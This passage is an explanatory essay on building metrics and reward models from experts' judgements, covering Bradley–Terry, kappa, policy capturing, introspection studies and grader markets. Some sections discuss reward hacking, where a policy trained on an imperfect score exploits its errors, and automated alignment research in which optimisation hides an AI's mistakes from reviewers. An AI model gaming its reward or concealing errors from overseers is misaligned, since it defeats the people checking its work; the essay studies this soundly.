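# Reward modelling from expert judgement: turning a specialist's sense of quality into a metric

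## What does it mean to turn an expert's judgement into a metric?

Reward modelling from expert judgement means collecting a specialist's assessments of the quality of work, using them to build a procedure that scores new work, and using the scores to rank or train AI systems. People do this because much professional work has no answer key to grade it against. The practice draws on machine learning, older research on grading translations and summaries automatically, and what psychologists and economists know about preferences.

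Suppose a lawyer receives five summaries of the same supply contract, each from a different AI system, and ranks them in ten minutes. When a colleague asks why she put the second above the third, she hesitates, then says the second opens with the termination clause. The colleague shows her a sixth summary that also opens with that clause, and she ranks it last. Her reason was true of the summary she preferred, but it was not the rule she was using to rank them.

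Her ordering is an *expert judgement*, a specialist's assessment of how good a piece of work in her field is. *Taste* is the part of that judgement she applies reliably but cannot fully state as rules. It has to be reliable because if she ordered the same five summaries quite differently next week, there would be little to capture. A *metric* is any procedure that takes an output and returns a number meant to track its quality. Word count is a metric, though a bad one. A better one might be an *LLM judge*, a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) prompted to grade or compare outputs. If developers train a model to score outputs and use its scores to train another model, the first is a *reward model* and the second is the *policy*. Summarising the contract well is a *non-verifiable task* because no program or answer key can check the result, so somebody has to judge it.

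### Where rewards come from

In reinforcement learning, the policy (the model being trained) produces several outputs for a prompt, and each output gets a numerical score called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely and outputs like the low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats. One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares each output's score with the average for its group. If four contract summaries score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the average is 0.55, so training pushes the policy towards the last two and away from the first two. The lawyer's judgement affects this training only through the four scores.

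Answers in mathematics and code are easy to score automatically. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the tests, and returns 1 or 0. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) writes this as a verifier V(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the output. Creative writing and summarisation have only a hidden quality function Q(x, y), which no verifier computes. The same is true of legal memos and research plans. Two memos can reach the same conclusion from the same cases, and a partner would still send only one of them to the client. A research plan's worth depends partly on experiments that nobody has run.

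Developers have good reasons to prefer a verifier where they can get one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, gives three, including that a program costs almost nothing to run and returns the same score every time, and that it is hard to game as long as it checks what the developer actually wants. That condition is hard to meet. Passing tests do not make code readable, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes more generally that verifiable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. A verifier also gives a cleaner signal than human preferences, where the hard part is estimating quality from noisy judgements, but successes can be so rare that the policy has little to learn from.

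*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports experiments on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones. Some models were trained on mathematics or general web questions with a verifier as the reward, and others were trained with a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended answers, the verifier-trained models scored 29.9 (mathematics prompts) and 35.1 (web prompts). With the reward model, the same two sources of prompts gave 34.3 and 47.8, and conversational prompts alone gave 61.2. Another model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web prompts, scored only 30.3, so more checkable data did not improve open-ended quality. However, an LLM judge decides AlpacaEval scores, so the experiment shows only that a learned reward raises a learned metric. A specialist might have ranked the models differently.

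A few researchers try to avoid the problem by changing the task. *From RLVR to RLSVR* describes a game in which the environment secretly makes one participant a "spy" and the others vote on who it is. The reward depends on the votes and the recorded identity. Since the environment assigned that identity, a program can check the guess exactly. But the program checks only the guess, and the researchers hope that the writing will improve as the play does.

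### Five steps, and what each can lose

All methods for the non-verifiable case share five steps. Developers *elicit* judgements from the expert, *represent* them in a form a computer can use, *score* new outputs with that representation, *validate* the scores against judgements they held back, and *optimise* a policy against the scores.

People can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it, as Nathan Lambert says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on the subject. But the form of the question affects their reply. Anthropic's early data collection for its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no middle, which forced raters to choose a side, while some public leaderboards let raters say the two answers are about the same. A lawyer who finds two summaries equally good will record a preference on the first scale and a tie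 on the second. If she ranks five summaries, her ranking contains ten pairwise comparisons but doesn't show how much better the first summary was than the others. Her preferences may also shift with the framing of the question or over the course of an afternoon.

Representing the judgements usually means compressing them into one number per output, commonly with the Bradley–Terry model, which converts comparisons into scores. The justification is a theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, which shows that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences satisfy certain conditions, including transitivity. Suppose the lawyer prefers summary A to B for accuracy, B to C for brevity and C to A for tone. No scores can reproduce all three choices, because A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A. Lambert argues that in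 practice essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold, and that helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, taste and the rater's own culture are all combined in the same number. Writing the criteria down as a rubric (a list against which a grader scores each output) avoids some of this mixing, but it keeps only what the expert managed to put into words, which could be the wrong part of the judgement for the lawyer with the termination clause.

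When the procedure scores work that the expert never saw, it may reward a feature that merely accompanied quality in her examples, such as length or a confident tone. LLM judges carry a further risk. Sebastian Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, cites two studies in which the amount of detail in a judge's instructions had little influence on its performance, and infers that such judges rely too heavily on criteria they absorbed in earlier training. If that is right, a judge may still apply those criteria when a developer puts the expert's standards in the prompt. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a reward model with no ground truth to consult also cannot tell a valid reasoning step from a plausible fabrication from the text alone.

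Validation can only catch errors that show up in the held-back judgements. If those come from the same lawyer on the same sort of contract, a high score is weak evidence about other lawyers or other contracts, and no evidence that she was right. Judgements can repeat consistently (reliability) without tracking what they should measure (validity). Predicting preferences well also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will improve a policy. Developers often choose reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark of comparisons, and Lambert calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

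Training a policy against an imperfect score amplifies the score's errors. With enough training, the score can keep rising while the true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

### How to measure agreement

Validating a metric requires measuring how closely it follows the expert. The simplest measure is *percentage agreement*, the share of cases in which the two give the same verdict. Its well-known weakness is that a metric can score highly without distinguishing good work from bad. If the lawyer finds nine summaries in ten acceptable, a metric that accepts every summary unread agrees with the lawyer 90% of the time.

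*Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each label. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

The denominator is the most agreement beyond chance that the raters could have reached, and the numerator is how much they did reach. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance. The table below uses made-up data in which a lawyer and an LLM judge each accept or reject every summary in two batches of 100, one mostly good and one evenly mixed.

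| | Mostly good batch | Evenly mixed batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 82 | 42 |
| Lawyer accepts, judge rejects | 8 | 8 |
| Lawyer rejects, judge accepts | 8 | 8 |
| Both reject | 2 | 42 |
| Percentage agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |

The lawyer and the judge agree on 84% of the summaries in both batches. In the mostly good batch, each accepts 90% of the summaries, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), and kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. The judge caught only two of the ten summaries the lawyer would have rejected in that batch, compared with 42 of 50 in the mixed batch.

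Statisticians disagree about how to interpret kappa. It depends on how common each label is, so kappas from different datasets are hard to compare. Pairwise comparisons are simpler. If the better output is equally likely to appear first or second, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the proportion of agreement minus one, so 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.46.

Neither number is very informative without knowing how often experts agree with each other, a rate called the *human ceiling*. If two experienced lawyers give the same verdict on three-quarters of summaries, a metric that agrees with one of them as often is doing about as well as the other lawyer.

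### Metrics and reward models are the same kind of object

The lawyer's firm might use its finished metric to decide which AI system to buy, and a developer might use the same metric to train one. Gehrmann argues in a position paper that the metric itself is no different in the two uses, because evaluation metrics and reward models both take a piece of generated content and return a score meant to match human preference. The score goes to people in the first use and to a training algorithm in the second.

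The research communities have nevertheless grown apart. Gehrmann counted citations from 2021 to 2025 and found that references from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the total. He then ran two small experiments to see whether the separation does any harm. The first tested CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters (tiny by current standards), on the hard part of a reward-model benchmark, where the task is to pick the translation that human raters scored higher. CometKiwi was right 86% of the time on English-to-Chinese, against 80% for GPT-4o, and 68% of the time on English-to-German, against 61%. It did much worse on translation into English, scoring 59% from both German and Chinese, while GPT-4o scored 71% and 77%. These results are better evidence that old metrics are worth trying than that they are reliable.

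In the second experiment, by contrast, Gehrmann prompted several language models to decide whether a summary was attributable to its source article, using 7,793 examples from SEAHORSE, a large collection of human ratings. The models' answers correlated with the human labels at between 0.42 and 0.50, while a dedicated metric trained on the same collection reached 0.59. Their accuracy was 70% to 74%, close to the 73% rate at which the human raters agreed with each other, which suggests they have little room left to improve. But the two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, which Gehrmann takes as a sign that they respond to similar features of the text. Agreement between two LLM judges is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people. Gehrmann allows that quirks in the human labels could explain part of the models' shortfall.

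A metric used as a training target needs to be more precise than one used only to compare systems. When a metric ranks two systems over 500 summaries, it can be wrong about many individual summaries as long as the errors cancel out. Training uses the individual scores, and in some methods the size of the gap between them, so errors that would cancel out in a ranking affect what the policy learns.

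Training on a metric also changes the outputs it has to score. Goodhart's law is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and early experience with text bears it out. Researchers who used word-overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE as rewards got policies that produced disfluent text with high scores. The same metrics had been tolerable for comparing systems that weren't trained on them. Newer metrics that compare meaning reduced the problem, and researchers could validate one (BLEURT, for instance) before trying it as a reward. Gehrmann still recommends against letting either kind of tool replace the other. A developer who trains on the lawyer's metric needs a separate check, because the policy may have learned to exploit the metric's mistakes.

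### The market for expert graders

AI companies together pay professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work, according to a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine excerpted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. Training on people's grades of chatbot answers had produced systems that sounded clever but were still unreliable. Software was the exception, because a machine can check whether code works. No comparable test exists for financial analysis or advertising copy, so the companies set out to create tests from the professionals' criteria. One job advertisement asked for taste to be expressed as rules, seeking experts in North American early-to-mid-teen humour who could "explain humor using clear, logical language".

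The best-documented buyer of this labour is Mercor, a San Francisco start-up whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes how Mercor's contractors sometimes write scoring guides, known as "evals" or "rubrics", which clients use to teach and grade models. A Wall Street Journal report in Mint gives top rates of $250 an hour for a dermatologist, $150 for poets and $45 for a video editor. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article. That averages roughly $133 a day each, or about three hours' pay at the video editor's rate.

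Investors expect the spending to continue. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier (CNA, *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round*, 2026). Its chief executive claimed in a post that the company has $3 billion in gross annualised revenue and more than 100 customers (NDTV, *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*, 2026).

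This spending doesn't guarantee good judgements. Lambert says a typical contract for human preference data costs around $500,000, and much of the first batches is thrown away while the buyer and vendor work out what they want. Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software, and a spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had caught some of them using AI to critique the AI, in which case the client pays for a specialist's judgement but receives an LLM's.

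### Research that no program can check

The same difficulty arises in AI alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Developers would like AI systems to do more of this research, which means training and testing them on it. *Can we safely automate alignment research* separates empirical alignment research, which resembles normal science and which people have a decent record of evaluating, from conceptual research, where people evaluate arguments mainly by thinking about them. The essay describes this method as comparatively weak.

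*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a more pessimistic case. A companion post of the same name defines "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" as tasks without clear evaluation criteria on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. This is a worse problem than the lawyer's. She struggled to explain her judgement, but everyone was content to treat it as the standard. Here the standard itself is biased in an unknown direction, and a metric that matched the experts perfectly would share their bias. Training could make this worse, because optimisation pressure would concentrate the mistakes of an AI doing research among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Systems that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, so a second AI opinion would add less than a second human one. The argument is a forecast about systems that developers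 have yet to build, and the paper names possible remedies, including better methods of oversight. But if the argument is correct, checking the metric against held-back expert judgements would not reveal the problem.

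## Can experts say what they are judging by?

Asking an expert what she looks for is the obvious way to turn her judgement into a metric, but she may not be able to explain it fully. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise faces and drive through traffic without being able to state the rules they follow. Polanyi called this *tacit knowledge*, and the lawyer's taste in contract summaries is an example.

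Programmers ran into this problem in the 1970s and 1980s when they built *expert systems*, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's decisions from hundreds of hand-written if–then rules. Extracting the rules from specialists took so much interviewing and revision that developers called it the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Psychologists had meanwhile tried ignoring what experts said about their judgements and inferring the rules from the judgements themselves.

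### Working out the rule from the ratings

This method is called *policy capturing*. A researcher describes a set of cases by the same measurable features, which psychologists call cues. The expert rates every case, and the researcher fits a linear regression that predicts her ratings from the cues. For the lawyer, the cues might be a summary's length, its number of factual errors and whether it mentions the termination clause. The regression gives each cue a weight, and the set of weights is her captured policy. The arithmetic is meant to reproduce her ratings, even if she doesn't do it in her head. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, credits the idea to Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, who suggested in 1923 that linear models could show "what is on the corn judge's mind".

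By the time Goldberg published *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), ten years of research had shown that a simple linear equation predicts a clinician's responses for many clinical decisions about as well as the clinician's reliability allows.

Predicting the expert doesn't show that her policy is any good. For that, researchers need something to compare it with, such as the diagnosis a patient eventually received. They usually make the comparison with the *lens model* of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, which treats the expert's judgement and the true outcome as two separate functions of the same cues. In the form that Ledyard Tucker gave it in 1964, the lens model equation is

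r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²).

Every term is a correlation:

- r_a (achievement) is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the true outcome.
- R_e (predictability) is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome.
- R_s (consistency) is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's own ratings.
- G (matching) is the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums. It is high when the judge weights the cues much as the outcome does.
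- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained, in the outcome and in the ratings.

Suppose a judge has G = 0.9, R_e = 0.8, R_s = 0.7 and C = 0. Her achievement is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. If her own captured policy replaces her, R_s becomes 1, because a formula applies its weights the same way every time, and achievement rises to G·R_e = 0.72. The formula was fitted only to her ratings, not to true outcomes, yet it predicts outcomes much better than she does.

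The improvement comes from removing noise. Goldberg points out that a clinician "has his days", when boredom, fatigue or distraction leads him to rate the same case differently than he otherwise would. These fluctuations have nothing to do with the patient and can only lower his accuracy. The regression averages them out and keeps his weights. Psychologists call replacing a judge with a model of her judgements *bootstrapping* (statisticians use the same word for something else).

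Bootstrapping fails when C is large. With the numbers above, √(1 − R_e²) is 0.6 and √(1 − R_s²) is about 0.71, so each 0.1 of C adds about 0.04 to the judge's achievement, and she matches her model when C reaches roughly 0.5. A C that high would mean that she knows something true that the listed cues leave out, or that she combines the cues in a valid way that no weighted sum can copy. For example, the lawyer might notice that a summary attributes the right to terminate to the wrong party. If the researcher recorded only whether the summary mentions termination, the model will discard that knowledge along with the noise.

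A low R_s can come from a tired judge or from one who uses information the researcher didn't list, and the regression can't separate the two. Asking the lawyer to rate some summaries twice can help. If she gives a summary the same unexpected rating both times, carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

### Twenty-nine clinicians and their models

Goldberg tested the idea on a task with known answers. Another psychologist, Paul Meehl, had collected the profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that gives each patient 11 scores. Meehl had 29 clinical psychologists rate each profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Other clinicians had diagnosed about half the patients as clearly psychotic and the rest as clearly neurotic. Goldberg regressed each psychologist's ratings on the 11 scores,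 without using the diagnoses.

The typical model's predictions correlated 0.31 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist's ratings. The models did better even though clinicians believed that psychotic and neurotic profiles differed in the pattern among the scores, which a weighted sum would destroy. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. When Goldberg built the models from only 86 profiles and tested them on the other 775, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

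In one of the seven samples, the psychologists clearly did better than their models, with a typical correlation of 0.20 against 0.13. G was only 0.24 in that sample and C was 0.19, which is close to what the equation predicts. The psychologists' weights were nearly useless for those patients, but something else in their reading of the profiles was useful.

Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. The average correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, better than the typical model of a single psychologist. Modelling the average lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the noise that a model removes. But averaging requires 29 specialists to read every case, whereas a model needs only one specialist to rate one batch. These correlations are all low. Even the best possible weighted sum of the 11 questionnaire scores reached only 0.46,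 so the questionnaire itself limited how accurate the psychologists and models could be.

### How much of the model comes from the expert?

A model could beat its expert without having captured anything particular to her. To check this, Dawes and his colleague Corrigan built 10,000 models with random weights for each of several tasks, keeping only the direction of each cue (whether more of it should count for or against). They also tried putting the cues on a common scale and weighting them equally. The table gives the correlation between predictions and true values in five studies, averaged over judges or models where there were several.

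| Task | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's clinicians) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' first-year grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of ellipses, set by a non-linear formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

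Equal weights beat the weights captured in the model of the judge in all five studies, and random weights beat them in three. Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at choosing which features matter and whether each one counts for or against, but poor at combining them. Once the right features are chosen, many sets of weights give nearly the same ranking.

He illustrates this with a study by Hillel Einhorn of patients with Hodgkin's disease. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, scored several features in each and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had essentially no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the feature scores did predict survival when Einhorn put them into a regression.

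This suggests that the expert should identify and score the features, and the scores should then be combined arithmetically, roughly as in a weighted rubric. But in most of Dawes's tasks the features were already numerical, while a legal memo is prose. Somebody has to decide what counts as a feature and recognise it in the text, which Dawes thought people did well and a formula could not do.

The way a researcher encodes the features can also determine whether an expert outperforms a model of her own judgements. Dawes knew of one published failure of bootstrapping, in which Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to pick out the 30 firms among 60 that would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their models 72%. Goldberg noticed that many of the financial ratios had very skewed distributions, so he rescaled them and rebuilt the models. After this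 change, 72% of the models outperformed their officers. An expert who outperforms her model may therefore have deeper knowledge, or the researcher may have encoded the features badly.

### Does the result hold outside a few studies?

The largest collection of evidence is Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis, *Determinants of linear judgment*. The 2007 working paper covers 259 sets of judging conditions from 78 papers and almost 320,000 individual judgements, while the published version (2008) covers 249 sets from 86 papers. In the working paper, the judges' average achievement was 0.55, and the average for their models (G·R_e) was 0.64. The models did better than the judges in every category of task and judge compared. Average C was only 0.05.

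The models look better in these data than they should, for two reasons. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy from the lens equation, and they acknowledge that a proper test requires new cases. Most of the data also came from laboratories, where researchers often generated the outcomes from the cues, so the judges could have no relevant knowledge beyond those cues.

In these data, experts' average C was 0.17, against 0.03 for novices, which suggests that experts more often used valid information missing from the list of cues. Putting the experts' average values into the lens equation gives their models a lead of only about 0.02 over the experts themselves, though this estimate is rough because averages hide a lot of variation between tasks. After allowing for differences between the tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts applied their policies more consistently than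 novices but weighted the cues no better.

In tasks with more than three cues, judges who had to infer the cue values themselves also reached a higher average achievement (0.62) than judges who received the values from the researcher (0.46). Replacing judges with models had a smaller advantage when the judges had to infer the values, as a lawyer does when she reads a summary. The two groups involved different tasks and different people, so the gap is suggestive at best.

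Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, restricted their analysis to 35 studies of realistic decisions in which nobody told the judges how they were doing. Models still beat judges on average. An earlier review, *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, had criticised such comparisons for not correcting for measurement error, and when Kaufmann and Wittmann made such corrections, the models' advantage grew. But ten clinicians who estimated patients' IQ from inkblot test results beat their models by 0.14 and 0.17 in two comparisons. Five students doing the same task beat theirs by 0.19, so experience probably doesn't explain why the clinicians did better than their models.

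Models outperformed judges by a wider margin when the standard was an objective outcome than when it was a test score or someone's opinion. For non-verifiable tasks, the standard is usually someone's opinion. The lawyer's firm could reasonably expect a formula fitted to her ratings to be more consistent than she is, but these studies give it less reason to expect a large gain in accuracy.

### The reasons people give

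A rubric, unlike a regression, depends on what the expert says about her own judgement. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that when people explain their judgements, they often aren't reporting observations of their own thinking, and may instead give a cause that sounds plausible for that kind of judgement.

In one experiment, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

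In another study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the messiness of the baby's crib. The cut made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported, but 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact. This is the error that should worry the author of a rubric, because an expert can sincerely offer a plausible criterion that has no effect on the judgement it is supposed to explain.

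Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the most informative test. Women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied five details, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant and then estimated how much each detail had influenced them. Their estimates correlated 0.94 with the true effects for judgements of her intelligence, but −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic she seemed and 0.11 for how flexible she seemed. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgements, and their guesses were about as accurate as the readers' estimates in every case. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were drawing on shared ideas about what ought to matter, which happen to be right about intelligence.

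By this account the lawyer's explanations should be most accurate where her profession has explicit rules, as it does for citations, and least accurate for qualities like persuasiveness. The experiment also suggests testing an expert's rubric against one written by someone who has never seen her judgements. A developer could compare how well each rubric predicts judgements that were not used to write either. If the expert's rubric predicts them no better, her explanations have added no information specific to her.

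An overall impression can also affect how people rate individual features. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, yet most students found them attractive in the warm one and irritating in the cold one. Students who saw the cold version insisted that these features had made them dislike him, when in fact disliking him had made them dislike the features. This complicates the advice to have experts score features separately, because a lawyer who dislikes a summary may score it low on every feature.

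These studies have limits, and Nisbett and Wilson list several. They picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people turned out to be no better. Some subjects may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. The experiments also cannot show that people would still be wrong if someone trained them to watch their own thinking or interrupted them in the middle of it. Most subjects were students or shoppers without long practice in judging stockings or job applicants.

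Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. They also reanalysed the job-applicant study with different statistics and found evidence that the readers had some access to their reasons. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats Nisbett and Wilson's dispute with the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon as typical of the polarised argument over introspection. Ericsson and Simon defended the reports people give while they are still working on a task. Later experiments on thinking aloud found considerable forgetting and fabrication in reports given afterwards. A developer who wants a lawyer's reasons would therefore do better to record her talking through the summaries as she reads them than to interview her the following week.

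Asking for reasons may also change the judgement. In 1991 Wilson and Jonathan Schooler reported that students who analysed why they liked or disliked several strawberry jams before rating them agreed less with trained tasters than students who only rated them did. Presumably the first group found reasons that were easy to put into words and adjusted their ratings to fit. A specialist with years of practice in describing her work may be less susceptible, but collecting her verdict before her reasons is an easy precaution.

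### Standards that change during grading

All of this assumes that the expert has a fixed standard, whether or not she can describe it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, 2024) describes a case where that assumption fails. Shankar and her colleagues built EvalGen, an interface for setting up automatic checks of a language model's outputs. EvalGen helps the user draw up criteria and generates several candidate checks for them, either short programs or prompts for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user grades a sample of outputs, and EvalGen selects the checks that agree best with those grades.

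Researchers have noticed an effect they call *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading the outputs helps them work out what their criteria are. Some criteria also seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, so that nobody could have written them down in advance.

Suppose the lawyer writes a rubric with points for accuracy, brevity and mentioning the termination clause. The thirtieth summary she grades meets all three criteria, so a metric built from this rubric would give it full marks. But it describes an ordinary late-payment fee in language so alarming that a client might panic. She marks it down and adds a criterion about proportion. It had never occurred to her that a summary could go wrong in that way, because none of her junior colleagues would write one like it.

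Drift also causes trouble for policy capturing. If the lawyer's standard changed at the thirtieth summary, a regression over all hundred blends her old policy with her new one. R_s falls, and a researcher would attribute this to inconsistency, although part of it comes from her learning. Averaging improves on a judge whose errors are random, but the change in her standard isn't random, so replacing her with the blended model would partly restore the standard she abandoned.

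The remedy is to treat the first rubric as a draft. The lawyer could grade a batch, revise her criteria and then regrade the early summaries without seeing her earlier marks. Her standard has changed if the two sets of marks differ mainly where the new criteria apply, whereas differences everywhere mean that her marking is inconsistent. One round of revision may not be enough when the metric serves as a reward, because training changes what the policy writes and the lawyer may need to see the new outputs before she knows how to judge them.

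## How do comparisons and ratings become a reward model?

A developer can train a reward model on the lawyer's verdicts alone, without depending on her explanations. The lawyer might rate each contract summary from 1 to 5 or pick the better of two summaries.

Rating requires a specialist to keep the same scale in mind all day. If she marks more harshly after lunch, a summary that would have earned a 4 in the morning gets a 3, and a stricter colleague might give it a 2. When she compares two summaries side by side, her strictness applies to both and cancels out.

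In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone used such comparisons as the basis for a theory of how to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the seriousness of crimes. He supposed that an item makes a slightly different impression each time a person considers it, with the impressions forming a bell curve around a typical value. The person chooses whichever item makes the stronger impression. They choose each item about half the time if the two typical values are nearly equal, and almost always choose the same one if the values are far apart. How often the person's choice changes therefore shows how close the two items are, whereas policy capturing treats an expert's inconsistency as noise.

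### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version that reward models use in 1952. Give each output a positive strength s, and let A's chance of beating B be A's share of their combined strength, s_A / (s_A + s_B). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the output's score or reward, gives

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B).

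The logistic function σ turns any gap between two rewards into the probability that A wins. The odds that A wins are e^(r_A − r_B), so the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. If A beats B in three of four judgements, the odds are 3 to 1 and the best-fitting gap is ln 3, or about 1.10.

To fit the scores, a developer looks for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. The probability of several independent choices is a product, and taking its logarithm turns the product into a sum. With the sign reversed, so that smaller is better, each comparison contributes

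loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l),

where r_w is the score of the winner and r_l the score of the loser. For the four judgements above, the total loss is 2.77 when the scores are equal. It falls to 2.25 at a gap of 1.10 and rises to 3.19 at a gap of 3, where the one judgement in B's favour becomes very improbable.

Each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the probability, under the current scores, of the opposite result. Suppose three of four judgements favour A over B, and A's score is 1.10 higher. Each judgement for A then raises A's score and lowers B's by 0.25, while the one for B does the reverse by 0.75. These changes cancel, so the scores stay the same.

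A reward model is a language model with a final layer that outputs one number, the score, instead of predicting the next word. It computes each score from the text, so it can also score summaries that nobody has compared. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss over thousands of pairs.

### What the formula assumes

The formula puts every output on a single scale, and a developer can test whether that is reasonable. If A beats B three times in four, and B beats C three times in four, the two gaps add up to 2.20, so A should beat C nine times in ten. If A beats C only six times in ten, the judges are probably weighing different things in different pairs.

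Cycles, such as the lawyer's conflicting choices for accuracy, brevity and tone, are the extreme case. If judges make each choice in the cycle the same way three times in four, the best fit gives all three outputs the same score. The reward model then predicts a 50% chance of either output being preferred in each pair, even though the judges were fairly consistent.

The loss also treats every judgement as separate evidence. Four verdicts from a lawyer who dislikes bullet points count as four, though they are closer to one verdict repeated four times. The loss makes no allowance for careless judging either. A variant called Crowd-BT adds a number for the quality of the judging. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses Crowd-BT in a test of office work and fits this number separately for different kinds of judgement, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

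Comparisons also leave the absolute level of quality unknown. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the gaps between them, so the loss stays the same. Two terrible summaries can give the same training signal as two excellent ones. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other outputs for the same prompt.

### Training on ratings instead

Unlike comparisons, ratings record an absolute level. A reward model can learn them by regression, with the loss (r − y)² for each output, where r is the predicted score and y the human rating. Testing ratings fairly against comparisons requires both for the same outputs, and few public datasets had both until *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) released one.

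The data vendor Scale AI sent each prompt and its two answers to between three and five annotators, who rated each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities. The annotators then said which answer was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not choose a tie, though they could reject both answers as invalid. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on these judgements, each starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must score the better of two answers higher. In the table, Δ is r_w − r_l and m is the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3.

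| What the reward model learned from | Loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | (r − y)² | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | −log σ(Δ) | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strength as a required margin | −log σ(Δ − m) | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strength as a weight | −m log σ(Δ) | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | both | 93.7 |

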